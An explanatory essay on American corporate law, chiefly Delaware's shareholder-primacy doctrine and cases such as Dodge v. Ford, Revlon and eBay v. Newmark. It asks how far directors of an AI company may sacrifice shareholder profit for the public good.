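# Shareholder primacy and public benefit corporation law: may an AI company's directors sacrifice profit for humanity?

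## What do directors owe, and to whom?

Shareholder primacy is the rule that directors must run a company for the long-term financial benefit of its shareholders, and may benefit other people only as a means to that end. American lawyers have argued for more than a century about how strictly the rule binds directors. The argument matters more now because an AI company's decision to release or shelve a powerful system affects a great many people who own no shares. Some AI companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, are public benefit corporations, which are for-profit companies whose directors must weigh a stated public benefit alongside shareholders' financial interests.

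### Who does what in a corporation

A corporation is a legal person that can own property, sign contracts and sue in its own name. Shareholders put in money and elect the directors. The directors, as a board, make the large decisions and choose the officers, such as the chief executive, who run the business from day to day. Under the Delaware Code's *§ 141. Board of directors*, the board has authority over the company unless the statute or the company's charter (its founding document, filed with the state) places it elsewhere.

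The shareholders of an AI company cannot order its board to release a model, but they can vote on who sits on the board. The candidates with the most votes normally take the seats, and the holders of a majority of the shares can usually remove a director without giving a reason. A shareholder's voting power need not match their share of the equity. Meta's Class B shares carry ten votes each, and when a Delaware judge, Vice Chancellor J. Travis Laster, described the arrangement in *McRitchie v. Zuckerberg* (2024), Mark Zuckerberg held 13.6% of the company's equity but a firm majority of its votes.

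Lawyers call shareholders "residual claimants" because shareholders are paid last. The law professor Michael Dorff explains in *Becoming a Public Benefit Corporation* that employees and lenders have contracts fixing what the company must pay them, while shareholders get whatever remains. Suppose an AI company takes in $10 billion in a year and owes $9 billion to its staff, chip suppliers and banks. Shareholders have a claim to the remaining $1 billion. If revenue falls by a tenth, nothing is left for them, but the company can still pay everyone else in full.

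Shareholders are paid last, which is also the standard argument for giving them the directors' loyalty. They have no contract that fixes their return, so they are unusually exposed to bad management, and a board can serve one group with one interest better than several groups that want different things. The argument is incomplete when a company's product can hurt bystanders, who have no contract with the company either and may lose more than an investment. The usual reply is that regulators should protect bystanders while directors look after shareholders. Dorff finds this unconvincing because companies may lobby over the regulations meant to restrain them, and a board devoted to profit has a strong reason to lobby for weaker ones.

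### Why Delaware's rules matter most

For the most part, state law governs relations among shareholders, directors and officers. The law that applies is that of the state where the company is incorporated, even if it does no business there. Courts in other states apply that law to the company's internal disputes under the internal affairs doctrine.

More than two-thirds of the Fortune 500 are incorporated in Delaware, as were nearly 70% of the American companies that held initial public offerings in 2025, according to the Delaware Division of Corporations' *Annual Report Statistics*. Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic are all Delaware corporations. Delaware has a specialist business court, the Court of Chancery, whose rulings are appealed directly to the Delaware Supreme Court. Judges in other states often use its reasoning.

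Scholars disagree about whether this dominance is healthy. William Cary thought that states compete for registration fees by shielding directors from lawsuits, a "race to the bottom". Ralph Winter replied that investors would pay less for shares in a company whose home state protected directors too much, which would give boards a reason to choose a state that protected investors adequately. These fees matter to Delaware, which Dorff reports expected taxes and fees on business entities to supply 28% of its budget in 2021.

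### The two duties

Directors are fiduciaries, which means they hold power over something that belongs to others and must use that power for the others' benefit. In the standard Delaware formula, they owe their duties "to the corporation and its stockholders".

James McRitchie sued Zuckerberg and Meta's other directors, arguing that they had to consider the whole economy when managing Meta. He pointed out that most of Meta's public shareholders are institutions with investments across the economy. If Meta raises its own profit by harming everyone else, those investors may lose more on their other holdings than they gain on Meta. Laster dismissed the suit because directors owe their duties to the corporation and "its" stockholders, which he read to mean shareholders as holders of stock in that one company. He added that founders who prefer McRitchie's model can write it into the charter.

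Laster (2026) returned to the subject in *Guilbeau v. Footprint International Holdco, Inc*, a dispute over a packaging company's financing. The company's board had recorded its "fiduciary duties to its stakeholders", a word that usually covers employees, customers and neighbours as well as investors. Laster wrote that this suggested "a less-than-perfect understanding" of to whom directors owe their duties. Delaware's case law on shareholder primacy determines how far an ordinary board may still help outsiders.

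One of directors' two fiduciary duties is loyalty, which requires them to act in good faith for the best interests of the corporation and to keep their private interests out of its decisions. In June 2024, for example, Tesla shareholders sued Elon Musk and the board, alleging that Musk had founded a rival AI company, xAI, and diverted Tesla's talent and resources to it, as Bloomberg Law reported in *Musk's xAI Is Taking Value From Tesla, Shareholder Suit Says* (2024). The duty of loyalty also covers legal compliance. According to *The Delaware Way*, a plain-language guide from the State of Delaware, directors may not cause a company to violate the law to make a profit, and they must try in good faith to see that it has policies for obeying the regulations that apply to it.

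The duty of care requires directors to inform themselves of the facts that matter to a decision and to read critically what managers give them. Courts generally intervene only for gross negligence, a drastic departure from what a careful fiduciary would do. An AI company's directors might breach this duty if they approved the release of a new model in ten minutes, without opening the safety test results they knew were in front of them.

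### How courts judge a board

Lawyers distinguish between the standard of conduct (what directors ought to do) and the standard of review (what a judge will check), and the two differ widely in Delaware.

Courts usually review directors' decisions under the business judgment rule. If most of the directors had no conflicting interest, informed themselves and acted in good faith, the court presumes that their decision was proper and does not ask whether it was wise. If such a board at an AI company studies the forecasts and spends $10 billion on a data centre that then stands half empty, the shareholders have no case, however much they lose. Courts defer because judges are not business experts and because shareholders would not want directors so afraid of hindsight that they never took a risk. If a majority of the board does have a conflict, the presumption can fall away, and the directors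 may have to prove that the deal was entirely fair to the company.

Even an informed and disinterested board is not allowed to commit waste, which is a decision so one-sided that no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve it, such as selling an AI company's best model to a stranger for one dollar. Courts very rarely find that a board has committed waste.

A company's charter can include an exculpation clause, which frees directors from paying damages for breaches of the duty of care. The Delaware Code's *§ 102. Contents of certificate of incorporation* (2024) sets the limits of such clauses. With one in place, the directors who never opened the safety results could lose in court but pay no damages. The clause cannot cover disloyalty, bad faith, a knowing violation of law or an improper personal benefit. Since 2022, companies have been able to extend it to senior officers, except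 in suits on the company's behalf.

When directors harm a company, the right to sue belongs to the company, which the directors control. A derivative suit gets around this by letting a shareholder sue on the corporation's behalf, usually against its directors, with any damages going to the corporation. The shareholder must first ask the board to act or show that asking would be futile. Under the Delaware Code's *§ 327. Stockholder's derivative action; allegation of stock ownership*, the plaintiff must also have owned at least one share at the time of the wrong, or have received it since by operation of law, such as by inheritance.

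Claims that a board failed to oversee its company fall under the duty of loyalty. According to Law360's *Alphabet Board Accused Of Ignoring 'Blazing Red' AI Flags*, Alphabet's board faces such a claim in federal court in California, in a derivative suit alleging that it ignored red flags about the unlawful use of creative works, images and voiceprints to train AI. Nobody yet knows how these claims will fare against AI companies. *Operational AI Washing*, a 2026 Law360 article by lawyers at the firm Akerman, found no final Delaware decision that applied this oversight duty to failures in governing AI.

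### May they, must they, and can anyone make them?

People who ask whether directors "can" put humanity first tend to conflate three questions: whether directors may sacrifice profit, whether they must, and whether anyone can enforce a duty to do so or a duty not to.

A board may be free to spend more on safety than regulators demand without having any duty to do so. McRitchie's suit failed because Laster found that Meta's directors had no duty to protect the wider economy at Meta's expense. The CLS Blue Sky Blog commentary *Compulsion No, Opportunity Yes in the Delaware Law of Externalities* (2024) accepts that result as unsurprising but raises the concern that the judge's broad wording might cast doubt on what boards *may* do for outsiders.

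Whether courts will enforce a duty is a separate question from what directors owe and to whom. In December 2025 the Delaware Supreme Court ruled on the pay package that Tesla's board had awarded Musk in 2018. According to the winning shareholder's lawyers, in Bernstein Litowitz Berger & Grossmann's *Law Firms Representing Tesla Shareholder Issue Statement in Response to Ruling* (2025), the justices agreed that the board had breached its duty, but they reversed the order cancelling the package and awarded only nominal damages, so Musk kept the pay. A court can also block a board's plan without awarding damages. In October 2026 the Court of Chancery barred the internet company Cloudflare from a share restructuring meant to preserve its founders' voting control, as recounted in Law360's *Del. Blocks Cloudflare Founder Control Recapitalization*. Such an order could matter far more than damages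 to a board that wants to do something drastic with an AI model.

Only some people can sue to enforce directors' duties. A member of the public injured by an AI system may sue the company for the injury, but cannot bring a derivative suit without owning stock. Shareholders can be blocked too. Tesla moved its registration to Texas in 2024 and adopted a bylaw that sends derivative claims to Texas courts. In April 2026 a Delaware judge dismissed suits that investors had filed just before the move, ruling on where such claims belonged and not on whether Musk had done wrong, according to Bloomberg Law's *Musk Beats Lawsuits Filed in Delaware Just Before Texas Move* (2026). The investors have appealed. Bloomberg Law's *Musk Move to Shift Tesla Cases to Texas Puts Pressure on Delaware* (2026) reports that Texas now lets companies restrict derivative suits. A board's duties might therefore look much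 the same on paper after a move, while fewer people could sue over a breach.

The law does not settle what directors have good reason to do, because it might permit a sacrifice that would achieve nothing or forbid one that would save lives.

### Four decisions to test the law on

A humanity-serving action here means a decision that a board makes for the sake of people in general and that lowers the company's expected value to its shareholders.

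"Expected" means that each possible outcome counts in proportion to its probability. Suppose withholding a dangerous model would cost a company $2 billion in sales, and releasing it would carry a 10% chance of a disaster costing the company $30 billion. The expected saving from withholding it is $3 billion, so shareholders come out $1 billion ahead, and the decision is ordinary prudence. If the chance of disaster is only 1%, the expected saving drops to $0.3 billion, and withholding the model costs shareholders a net $1.7 billion. If the board still withholds it to protect the people the disaster would hurt, it has taken a humanity-serving action.

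The purpose matters because many decisions lose money by mistake, and many that look generous are meant to increase profit. Dick's Sporting Goods gave up profits when it stopped selling guns at hundreds of its stores. But Dorff notes that its directors could argue the change would win over other customers, and sales at those stores did rise. A board that made the change because it expected higher sales would not have sacrificed profit in the sense meant here.

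Four decisions will serve as tests, ordered roughly by how hard they would be to undo. We assume in each case that the board expects the decision to hurt shareholders and makes it for humanity's sake.

1. **Holding back a finished model for six months.** Shareholders would lose half a year of sales, and perhaps some customers for good, while the company went on paying for staff and computing power.
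2. **Pledging a large share of future profits to the public.** A share is worth roughly the profits its holder can expect from it, so a binding pledge of half of all future profits would take away about half of the shares' value.
3. **Stopping frontier development and assisting a rival.** Frontier development is the building of models more capable than any yet made. Shareholders would keep the income from existing products until customers moved on, lose the growth they had paid for, and see their own company's knowledge strengthen a competitor.
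4. **Deleting the model weights and dissolving the company.** The weights are the learned numbers that make up a trained model, and without them the company would have to train it again from scratch. Shareholders would divide whatever cash, chips and buildings remained after the creditors had taken their share, which might be nothing.

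## What did Dodge v. Ford decide?

American arguments about shareholder primacy usually start from *Dodge v. Ford Motor Co* (1919), a dispute over dividends. The Michigan Supreme Court ordered Ford to pay its shareholders about $19.3 million but let it continue building a giant factory that two of them wanted to stop. Lawyers remember the case for one sentence about the purpose of business corporations rather than for either ruling, and they still argue about whether that sentence counts as law. Rhee (2023) counted 1,145 citations of the case in law reviews.

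### The cash and the plan

When Ford Motor began business in 1903, the brothers John and Horace Dodge together took shares with a face value of $10,000. By 1916 they owned a tenth of the company, a stake they valued at $50 million or more. Henry Ford owned 58%, and nobody could join the board without his support. According to the Henry Ford museum's catalogue entry *1918 Dodge Brothers Touring Car*, the Dodges had also supplied the company with engines and other parts for years before they launched their own car in 1914. The court's opinion does not mention the rival car.

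In the year to July 1916 the company sold 472,350 cars and made a profit of almost $60 million. Its surplus, meaning its assets minus its debts and the shareholders' stated capital, was nearly $112 million. Much of that was invested in factories and materials, but the company also held nearly $54 million in cash and municipal bonds.

Shareholders received a regular dividend of 5% a month on the stated capital of $2 million, which came to $1.2 million a year, or about 2% of the latest annual profit. They had received much more from special dividends, which the board declared when it had cash to spare and which totalled $41 million between December 1911 and October 1915. In the summer of 1916, Ford decided that the company would pay only the regular dividend "for the present", and he testified that he had no end date in mind.

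Henry Ford wanted the money for expansion. The board approved $11.3 million for blast furnaces, a foundry and docks on the River Rouge, near Detroit, so that the company could make its own iron. The company also planned to spend about $9.9 million to roughly double its Highland Park plant, and it cut the price of a car from $440 to $360. The judges estimated that it could have sold more than 600,000 cars in the coming year at the old price, so the company gave up at least $48 million by cutting it.

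The Dodges wrote to Ford in September 1916 to demand half of the cash. By the time they sued on 2 November, they wanted at least three-quarters of it and an end to the expansion. Six days later the board declared a special dividend of $2 million.

### A dividend, but no halt to the factory

The trial court gave the brothers most of what they wanted. In December 1917 it ordered a dividend of $19,275,385.96, half of the company's July 1916 cash, minus the special dividends paid since the suit began. It also banned the River Rouge ironworks, capped the company's total assets, and ordered Ford and two fellow directors to repay whatever the company had spent on the ironworks during the lawsuit. On appeal, the Michigan Supreme Court upheld the dividend and reversed the rest.

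Under the undisputed legal test, directors decide whether to pay a dividend, and courts step in only for something like fraud, bad faith or an abuse of discretion. Justice Ostrander, who wrote the opinion, thought the company's finances justified stepping in. The whole expansion would cost about $24.2 million, including $3 million for land and other expenses. If the company had paid all of it on the first day, it would still have had nearly $30 million left. In fact, the bills would arrive gradually, while customers paid cash for new cars every day. The company could afford both the factory and a large dividend, so refusing the dividend was arbitrary.

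Dividends go to all shareholders in proportion to their holdings, so the Dodges, with a tenth of the shares, were due about $1.9 million of the $19.3 million. Henry Ford, who had lost on the dividend issue, was due about $11.2 million.

Ostrander wrote of the expansion that judges "are not business experts". The company could raise its prices again at any time, so nobody could predict what the larger business would eventually earn, and its record suggested that its managers were capable. He had no doubt that philanthropic feelings had strongly influenced Ford's policy, but he was not convinced that their effect on how the business was run threatened the shareholders.

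The judges also let the price cut stand, though the Dodges had argued that a compulsory dividend would force the company to charge more. The cut was the most expensive act of generosity in the case, worth at least $48 million in a single year. People who cite the decision as proof that directors may not be generous with a company's money tend not to mention that the court left the cut in place.

Roe (2021), in *Dodge v. Ford*, finds it odd that the court trusted the board's judgment about building the factory but not about how to pay for it. He argues that the company could not have kept paying out profits at the rate the order implied without running short of operating cash. The trial court's ruling was at least consistent, because it also barred the company from expanding, which reduced its need for cash.

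### Was the sentence about purpose necessary?

In his reasoning for these rulings, Ostrander wrote that people set up and run a business corporation "primarily for the profit of the stockholders". He added that directors could choose how to pursue that end but could not replace it with another. They could set wages, working hours and prices, or build a hospital for the workers, but not adopt a general plan to benefit mankind at the shareholders' expense.

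In 2008 Lynn Stout, then a law professor at UCLA, argued that law schools should stop teaching the case. Her main objection was that the famous sentence is dictum, a judge's remark that the outcome does not depend on. Later courts may ignore dictum, whereas a holding, which is a ruling the judges needed to reach their result, binds the lower courts of the same state. She also argued that no modern jurisdiction follows the rule, according to *Dodge v. Ford and the Proper Purpose of a Corporation* (Stout and Macey, 2008), a joint summary of her debate with the Yale professor Jonathan Macey.

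In *Why We Should Keep Teaching Dodge v. Ford Motor Co*, Bainbridge (2023) replies that the sentence was a holding because the dividend order depended on it. Building on Macey's argument, he reasons that the court could order a dividend only if the directors had abused their discretion. To find an abuse, it had to conclude that they were running the company mainly for the benefit of people other than its shareholders. That conclusion would show an abuse only if directors must run a company mainly for its shareholders.

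The second step is too strong. After the passage on purpose, Ostrander assumed for the sake of argument that the expansion was in the shareholders' best ultimate interest, and asked whether the company could still justify withholding a special dividend. He answered with the cash calculation, concluding that even with the court "accepting and approving the plan of the directors", they had a duty to pay out a very large amount. On that reasoning, a board with purely commercial motives and the same idle cash might have lost too.

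The sentence is best read as a considered statement of principle, though the court did not strictly need it to decide the case. Stout understated its importance when she called it "an offhand remark". Ostrander was answering Ford's lawyers, who had argued that directors' motives are irrelevant so long as their acts are within their lawful powers. The sentence also helps explain why hoarding cash could be an abuse, since directors with no particular obligation to shareholders could keep $30 million in the company for as long as they liked.

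The principle was hardly disputed in the case. Ford's own lawyers conceded that a manufacturing company could not make humanitarian work its principal business. Courts had been saying similar things for years. Bainbridge recounts that in 1896 a New York judge let the piano maker Steinway help pay for a church, a school, a library and baths for its workers, partly because the spending benefited the company's property. An annotation published with the decision in 1919 treated the principle as already recognised in earlier cases.

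The scope of the principle is less certain. Bainbridge cites Merrick Dodd, an early advocate of corporate social responsibility, who admitted in a 1932 article that the case reflected the orthodox view. But Roe quotes a footnote from the same article in which Dodd doubted that the court's language or its order required directors to maximise profit without qualification. Some scholars emphasise the word "primarily", which seems to leave room for secondary aims. Bainbridge calls this "a very weak reed", and the text supports his reading, because Ostrander went on to say that directors may not reduce profits to devote them to other purposes.

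### One dominant owner, one state

Stout also argued that the case is really about a controlling shareholder who mistreated the minority. Ford Motor was a close company, with few shareholders and no public market for its shares. An unhappy shareholder in a listed company can sell, but the Dodges complained that they could sell only for less than their shares were worth. A controlling owner who cuts off dividends in that situation may hope to buy the others out cheaply. Ostrander himself wrote of the duties directors owe to "protesting, minority stockholders".

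Ford answered the charge in a newspaper statement, reprinted by Kawaguchi (2014) in *Introduction to Dodge v. Ford Motor Co*, saying that he could not cost the Dodges $10 without costing himself $58. His arithmetic was right, but the defence is weak because he stood to recover his share of the loss later if the brothers sold to him at a low price. Roe gives better reasons to doubt that a squeeze-out explains the whole affair. The factory and the high wages cost far more than Ford could have saved on the Dodges' shares. The brothers were also not desperate for money, since their own car company's sales grew tenfold between 1915 and 1919.

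Bainbridge replies that most lawyers of the time read the decision as a rule for corporations generally, and that Delaware judges later said much the same about public companies with no controlling shareholder. He is right about the wording, which has no exception for large or listed companies. Stout's reading better explains why the judges were willing to order a dividend, which courts rarely do. A privately held AI company with a dominant founder would resemble Ford Motor more than a listed company with thousands of shareholders would.

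Stout also asked why anyone should rely on a case that was nearly a hundred years old. Bainbridge answers that precedents do not weaken with age, and that Michigan's highest court repeated the principle in April 2022. Michigan has therefore not abandoned the rule, but this proves little about other states, whose courts are free to disagree. Courts in West Virginia and Missouri have cited the case with approval. A lawyer writing on JD Supra found no California court that had adopted the decision, and only one published California opinion that cited it.

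Delaware law governs most AI companies. The leading modern Delaware case is *eBay v. Newmark* (2010). Miller (2023) argues in *Delaware Law Requires Directors to Manage the Corporation* that the state's Supreme Court had settled the question in shareholders' favour long before that case.

### Ford's testimony

Whatever its standing as precedent, directors learned from the case to be careful about the reasons they give. In a 1917 cross-examination that Kawaguchi quotes, the Dodges' lawyer, Elliot Stevenson, asked Ford what the company was organised for, if not for profits. Ford answered that it was "to do as much good as we can, everywhere, for everybody concerned". He stood by his statement in an interview that the company should not make "such awful profits" on its cars, and added that it did not seem able to keep profits down. The law professor Todd Henderson ranks this testimony among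 the worst ever given by a corporate defendant.

Ford further damaged his defense with a published statement that his ambition was to employ more men and "to spread the benefits of this industrial system to the greatest possible number". He admitted in his written answer to the lawsuit that this was his ambition.

Yet there was a good business case for nearly everything he was doing. Bainbridge notes that the company's share of new-car sales rose from 9.7% in 1909 to 42.4% in 1917, after years of price cuts. The $5 daily wage, introduced in 1914, helped cut annual workforce turnover from over 400% to 15%. Ford claimed that the company would halve its iron costs by making its own, saving nine or ten dollars a car. At the planned output of 800,000 cars, that comes to between $7 million and $8 million a year, against an outlay of $11.3 million.

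Bainbridge believes that the court would likely have approved Ford's plans if he had defended them in commercial terms. But Ford did so in his written answer. He said that the company was far behind on its orders, that regular price cuts had made it prosperous, and that the expansion served the shareholders' best interests. The judges gave this account enough credit to let the factory go ahead. His testimony, however, gave them the impression that he thought shareholders "should be content to take what he chooses to give", and this counted against him on the dividend. It is hard to say how much it counted, because the calculation about cash might have decided that issue by itself.

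Roe suggests that Ford talked like this under oath because the truth would have been bad for business. On Roe's account, Ford was sharing a monopoly's profits with his workers to keep them productive and out of a union. Saying so in public would have offended both the workers and his customers, and it would have been awkward in a lawsuit that accused him of building an illegal monopoly. Others think he meant what he said.

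Directors since then have had good reason to describe their generosity as good business. Stout observed that courts protect a board's decision if they can see any plausible connection to a future benefit for shareholders, however unlikely. Bainbridge accepts that judges usually stay out of such decisions but insists that the duty to shareholders exists even when no judge will enforce it. Macey similarly calls shareholder wealth maximisation an ethical requirement even where enforcement is practically impossible. If Bainbridge and Macey are right, the duty binds every board, but the directors most likely to lose in court are those who admit to ignoring it.

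An AI company's board could justify holding back a finished model for six months by saying that a dangerous failure would drive customers away. The directors can honestly give that reason if they believe the delay will pay for itself, as Ford could have said about his factory. But a director who expects shareholders to lose money and supports the delay for humanity's sake would be lying if they claimed a business reason under oath.

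## Must the board of an ordinary company put shareholders first?

In Delaware, the board of an ordinary company, meaning one that is not a public benefit corporation, must put shareholders first. But judges usually let a board do as it likes if it has a plausible business reason, and they rarely ask whether a particular act of generosity will earn back its cost. The rule, known as shareholder primacy, comes mainly from disputes over the control or sale of companies, where judges examine directors' conduct more closely. Directors' latitude comes mostly from cases about everyday business.

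### The rule, in four cases

In April 1985 Mesa Petroleum, which already owned about 13% of the oil company Unocal, offered $54 a share in cash for another 37%. It planned to pay the remaining shareholders in securities supposedly worth $54, which Unocal called junk bonds. Even shareholders who thought the price too low had a reason to sell, because they might end up with the bonds if they held out. Unocal's bankers valued the company at more than $60 a share. The board, most of whose members were independent, responded that if Mesa's bid succeeded, Unocal would buy out every remaining shareholder except Mesa for debt with a face value of $72 a share.

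In *Unocal Corp. v. Mesa Petroleum Co.* (1985), the Delaware Supreme Court upheld Unocal's defence against a takeover bid. It held that directors who resist a takeover must have reasonable grounds for seeing a threat to the company and must respond in proportion to it. When judging the threat, they could consider the effect on creditors, customers, employees and "perhaps even the community generally". Advocates for those groups have relied on the phrase ever since, though the outcome did not depend on it. Unocal's plan was meant to protect shareholders, and it would have added $6 billion or more of debt, forcing the company to cut back exploratory drilling.

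A takeover fight at the cosmetics company Revlon soon tested the phrase's legal force. In August 1985 Ronald Perelman's company, Pantry Pride, made a hostile bid of $47.50 a share. Revlon's board bought back 10 million shares, paying mostly in notes, a form of tradable debt. The notes' terms restricted further borrowing, which made a takeover harder. In October the board agreed to a friendly buyout by the investment firm Forstmann Little and prepared to waive those terms. The price of the notes fell from about 100 to 87.50, and angry noteholders threatened to sue.

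Forstmann then offered $57.25 a share, a dollar more than Pantry Pride's latest bid, and promised to support the value of the notes. In return, the board agreed not to negotiate with other bidders and accepted a $25 million cancellation fee. If a rival acquired 40% of the shares, Forstmann would also have the option to buy two Revlon divisions for at least $100 million less than Revlon's own bankers thought they were worth. Pantry Pride then bid $58 and asked the courts to block the deal's protective terms.

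Justice Moore (1986), in *Revlon, Inc. v. MacAndrews & Forbes Holdings, Inc.*, upheld an order blocking deal terms that favored one bidder for Revlon. He wrote that a board may generally consider other groups, "provided there are rationally related benefits accruing to the stockholders". But once the sale of the company had become inevitable, the directors were "auctioneers" who had to get shareholders the best price, and concern for anyone else was out of place. The noteholders' contract allowed the covenants protecting them to be waived, and the directors owed them nothing beyond that contract. Moore also noted that the deal mainly benefited the directors, who had avoided a lawsuit from the noteholders.

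The next case was about which investors' interests a board must serve. Trados made translation software, and its venture capital backers held preferred stock, which entitled them to $57.9 million of any sale price before the common shareholders received anything. In 2005 the board sold the company for about $60 million. Managers received $7.8 million under a bonus plan, the preferred shareholders received the other $52.2 million, and the common shareholders got nothing. Most of the directors either represented the venture investors or stood to receive bonuses. Marc Christen, who owned about 5% of the common stock, sued the directors.

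Laster (2013) stated the rule most fully in *In re Trados Inc. Shareholder Litigation*. Shareholders cannot withdraw their money from a corporation, which may last forever, so directors must maximise its long-term value for the shareholders who are paid last. Directors may consider other groups only "instrumentally to advance that end", a phrase Laster quoted from Leo Strine, who then headed the Court of Chancery. The preferred shareholders' special rights were contractual, like the rights of Revlon's noteholders, and the board had no duty to put those rights first. Directors do not have to obey even a majority of shareholders if they believe in good faith that another course will serve shareholders better.

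The Trados directors did not treat the common shareholders fairly, but they owed no damages. According to the start-up law blog The Venture Alley, the court found that the common stock was worth nothing before the sale, so a price of zero was fair. Many AI start-ups sell preferred stock to raise money, so their boards could face the same conflict between preferred and common shareholders.

Craigslist is the nearest modern counterpart to Ford Motor. It ran the most popular classified advertising site in the United States with about 34 staff, and it charged only for job advertisements in certain cities and apartment listings in New York. Its founder, Craig Newmark, and its chief executive, James Buckmaster, owned most of the stock. eBay bought 28.4% in 2004, in a $32 million deal that paid the two men $8 million each. In 2007 eBay launched a competing site, as its contract allowed.

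Newmark and Buckmaster consulted lawyers for six months and then, as directors, took three measures against eBay:

- They adopted a "poison pill", a plan that penalises anyone who builds up a large block of shares. It prevented eBay from selling its whole stake to a single buyer.
- They staggered the directors' terms, so that eBay could no longer elect a director with its own votes.
- They offered new shares to any shareholder who gave the company first refusal on its stock. eBay declined, and its stake shrank to 24.9%.

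The two men defended the pill as a way to protect Craigslist's public-service culture after their deaths. In *eBay Domestic Holdings, Inc. v. Craig Newmark and James Buckmaster* (2010), Chancellor Chandler cancelled the pill and the share offer but left the staggered terms in place. He said he admired the men's wish to serve communities. But he ruled that, because they had chosen a for-profit corporation and accepted millions of dollars from eBay, they had to, at a minimum, promote the company's value for its shareholders.

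eBay had challenged only the three measures, and the judge did not order Craigslist to make more money, though people sometimes cite the case as if he had. He also found that the talk of culture was a pretext and that the pill was meant to punish eBay for competing, so the two men would probably have lost even under a more permissive rule about corporate purpose. There was also a business case for their generosity, as there had been for Ford's. Chandler suggested that the free advertisements attracted the users who made the paid ones worth buying. Buckmaster testified that the company's success depended on its public mission, but Chandler found that neither man had seriously tried to prove that the culture raised profits.

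### Is the question settled?

Miller thinks these cases settle the question, and that a lawyer who told a Delaware board otherwise would be committing malpractice. In his account, directors must always aim to benefit shareholders but have great freedom in choosing how. He traces both halves of *Revlon* to an 1883 English case, *Hutton v. West Cork Railway*, in which a company that was winding up wanted to pay its directors compensation it did not owe them. A continuing company could have made such payments because the goodwill might benefit it later, but a company that was closing had no such justification. This should concern any board that hopes to serve the public while dissolving its company.

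Strine, who later became Delaware's Chief Justice, reads the law the same way but draws a different lesson. In 2012 he argued that it is naive and dangerous to expect for-profit companies to serve the common good when it would cost them money, and that society therefore needs strong regulation. The law professor David Yosifon also agrees with Miller about what Delaware law requires, but wants to change it.

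Other scholars, including Lynn Stout and Lyman Johnson, have denied that the law is so clear. They point out that Delaware's statute allows companies to pursue any lawful business or purpose and does not require directors to maximise profit. The plainest statements of the rule come from the Court of Chancery, a trial court, and the best-known Supreme Court statements come from takeover cases. None of the four cases above concerned an ordinary operating decision, such as what to charge for a product or when to launch it.

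Miller and Strine make the stronger argument. Moore used his rule to reach his result, since he looked for a benefit to shareholders from protecting the noteholders and found none. Delaware judges have repeated the rule for decades, and *The New Unocal* (2023) notes that years of debate about stakeholders have done little to change the legal rules. The doubters are right that judges have had few occasions to apply the rule to everyday decisions, so its practical force remains uncertain.

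Whether a company can opt out is less clear. Laster has written that a corporation may narrow its purpose in its charter. In his example, the directors of a company chartered only to run a river ferry cannot switch to building a toll bridge, however profitable, and the ferry's workers and passengers benefit. He also thought an ordinary corporation could adopt a charter clause like those of public benefit corporations. Neither remark decided the case in which he made it. J. S. Liptrap, in *Delaware Chancery Weighs In on Maximizing Shareholder Value* on the CLS Blue Sky Blog, believes Laster is probably right. When Delaware's legislature amended its corporate statute in 2024, partly to undo another of Laster's rulings, it did not address this view, but its silence is weak evidence. Bainbridge thinks shareholder primacy is inherent in the corporation and opting out is unlikely to work. An AI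 company that relied on such a clause would be taking a legal risk.

### How the rule gained its standing

Americans have not always favoured shareholder primacy. Lipton (2025) recounts in *The Legitimation of Shareholder Primacy* that after the Second World War people expected business leaders to run companies for the community at large, and so to show that capitalism served the general welfare better than communism. The public accepted managers' power because it trusted their skill and character. That trust faded after the business scandals of the 1960s and 1970s, and shareholder primacy became the preferred check on managers.

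The rule was attractive because it seemed politically neutral. Shareholder returns are easy to measure, and the rule left markets and elected governments to protect everyone else. It also suited Delaware, which has 0.3% of the country's population but whose law guides the use of trillions of dollars. Under the rule, Delaware's judges can say that they make no social policy and only hold directors to a neutral standard. Lipton reads the judges' bluntest statements of the rule as "something like a cry for help", in which they announce that corporate law will not restrain corporations and that somebody else has to.

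She thinks the attempt to keep politics out has failed, because the public will accept the system only if it visibly produces good results for society. Her historical account does not make the rule less binding, but it weakens the case for the rule wherever outside regulation is limited. The makers of a new and dangerous technology may well move faster than their regulators.

### How a board can give money away

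When a shareholder sues over a generous decision, the judge looks only for "any rational business purpose", a phrase *Unocal* quoted from an earlier case, unless the shareholder can allege facts that defeat the business judgment rule. Chandler wrote that under this rule his court would not question rational judgments that charity, higher wages or a particular company culture "ultimately promote stockholder value".

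Judges may even think of the purpose themselves. In the 1960s the Chicago Cubs were the only major-league baseball team that played no night games at home, because Philip Wrigley, who owned about 80% of the club, refused to install floodlights. A minority shareholder, William Shlensky, blamed the refusal for the club's losses. According to his complaint, Wrigley thought that baseball was a daytime sport and that night games would spoil the neighbourhood, and had admitted that he was not interested in whether lights would help the club financially.

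An Illinois appeals court threw out the case in 1968, in *Shlensky v. Wrigley*. The judges reasoned that fans might stay away from a ballpark in a run-down district, and that the club had an interest in the value of its property. They did not claim that Wrigley had considered this, and they declined to say whether he was right about the lights. Shlensky lost because he had alleged no fraud, illegality or conflict of interest. The club was a Delaware corporation, but an Illinois ruling does not bind Delaware's courts. Chandler did not show Craigslist's directors the same deference, because a board that adopts a poison pill has to justify it.

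Directors have still more discretion because they choose how far ahead to look. Miller acknowledges that a claim about "long-term" value depends on a forecast, an investment horizon and a discount rate, which is the annual percentage by which investors mark down future money. Suppose an AI company spends $1 billion on safety research that it expects to bring in an extra $2 billion in ten years. At a discount rate of 5%, that income is worth about $1.23 billion today, so the research makes money for shareholders. At 10%, it is worth about $0.77 billion, so the research is partly a gift. A judge applying the business judgment rule would not choose between the two rates.

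In 1951 A.P. Smith, a New Jersey maker of valves and fire hydrants, gave $1,500 to Princeton University, and some shareholders objected. The company's president testified that the gift was a sound investment that would earn goodwill, and the New Jersey Supreme Court upheld the gift in 1953. The judges looked beyond the benefit to the company and wrote about the role private universities play in preserving a free society, reflecting the attitudes of the period that Lipton describes.

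Delaware's statute gives companies the power to make donations for the public welfare. In *Theodora Holding Corp. v. Henderson* (1969), the Court of Chancery considered a family-controlled company's gift of stock worth about $528,000 to a foundation, for a camp for underprivileged boys. The judge, William Marvel, asked whether the amount was reasonable, using as a guide the federal tax rule that then let companies deduct gifts of up to 5% of their income. The gift fell within that limit. He also reasoned that philanthropy helps to justify large private fortunes, so even the shareholder who sued would benefit in the long run. Almost any gift would pass that second part of the test, so the main constraint is the size of the gift.

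Einer Elhauge, a Harvard law professor, argued in *Sacrificing Corporate Profits in the Public Interest* (2005) that directors who use this freedom have a right to be generous and do not merely escape punishment. He reasoned that even a legislature that cared only about shareholders would want courts to defer to boards, because judges who second-guessed every decision would cost shareholders more than the occasional sacrifice does. That deference inevitably leaves managers some discretion to give up profit.

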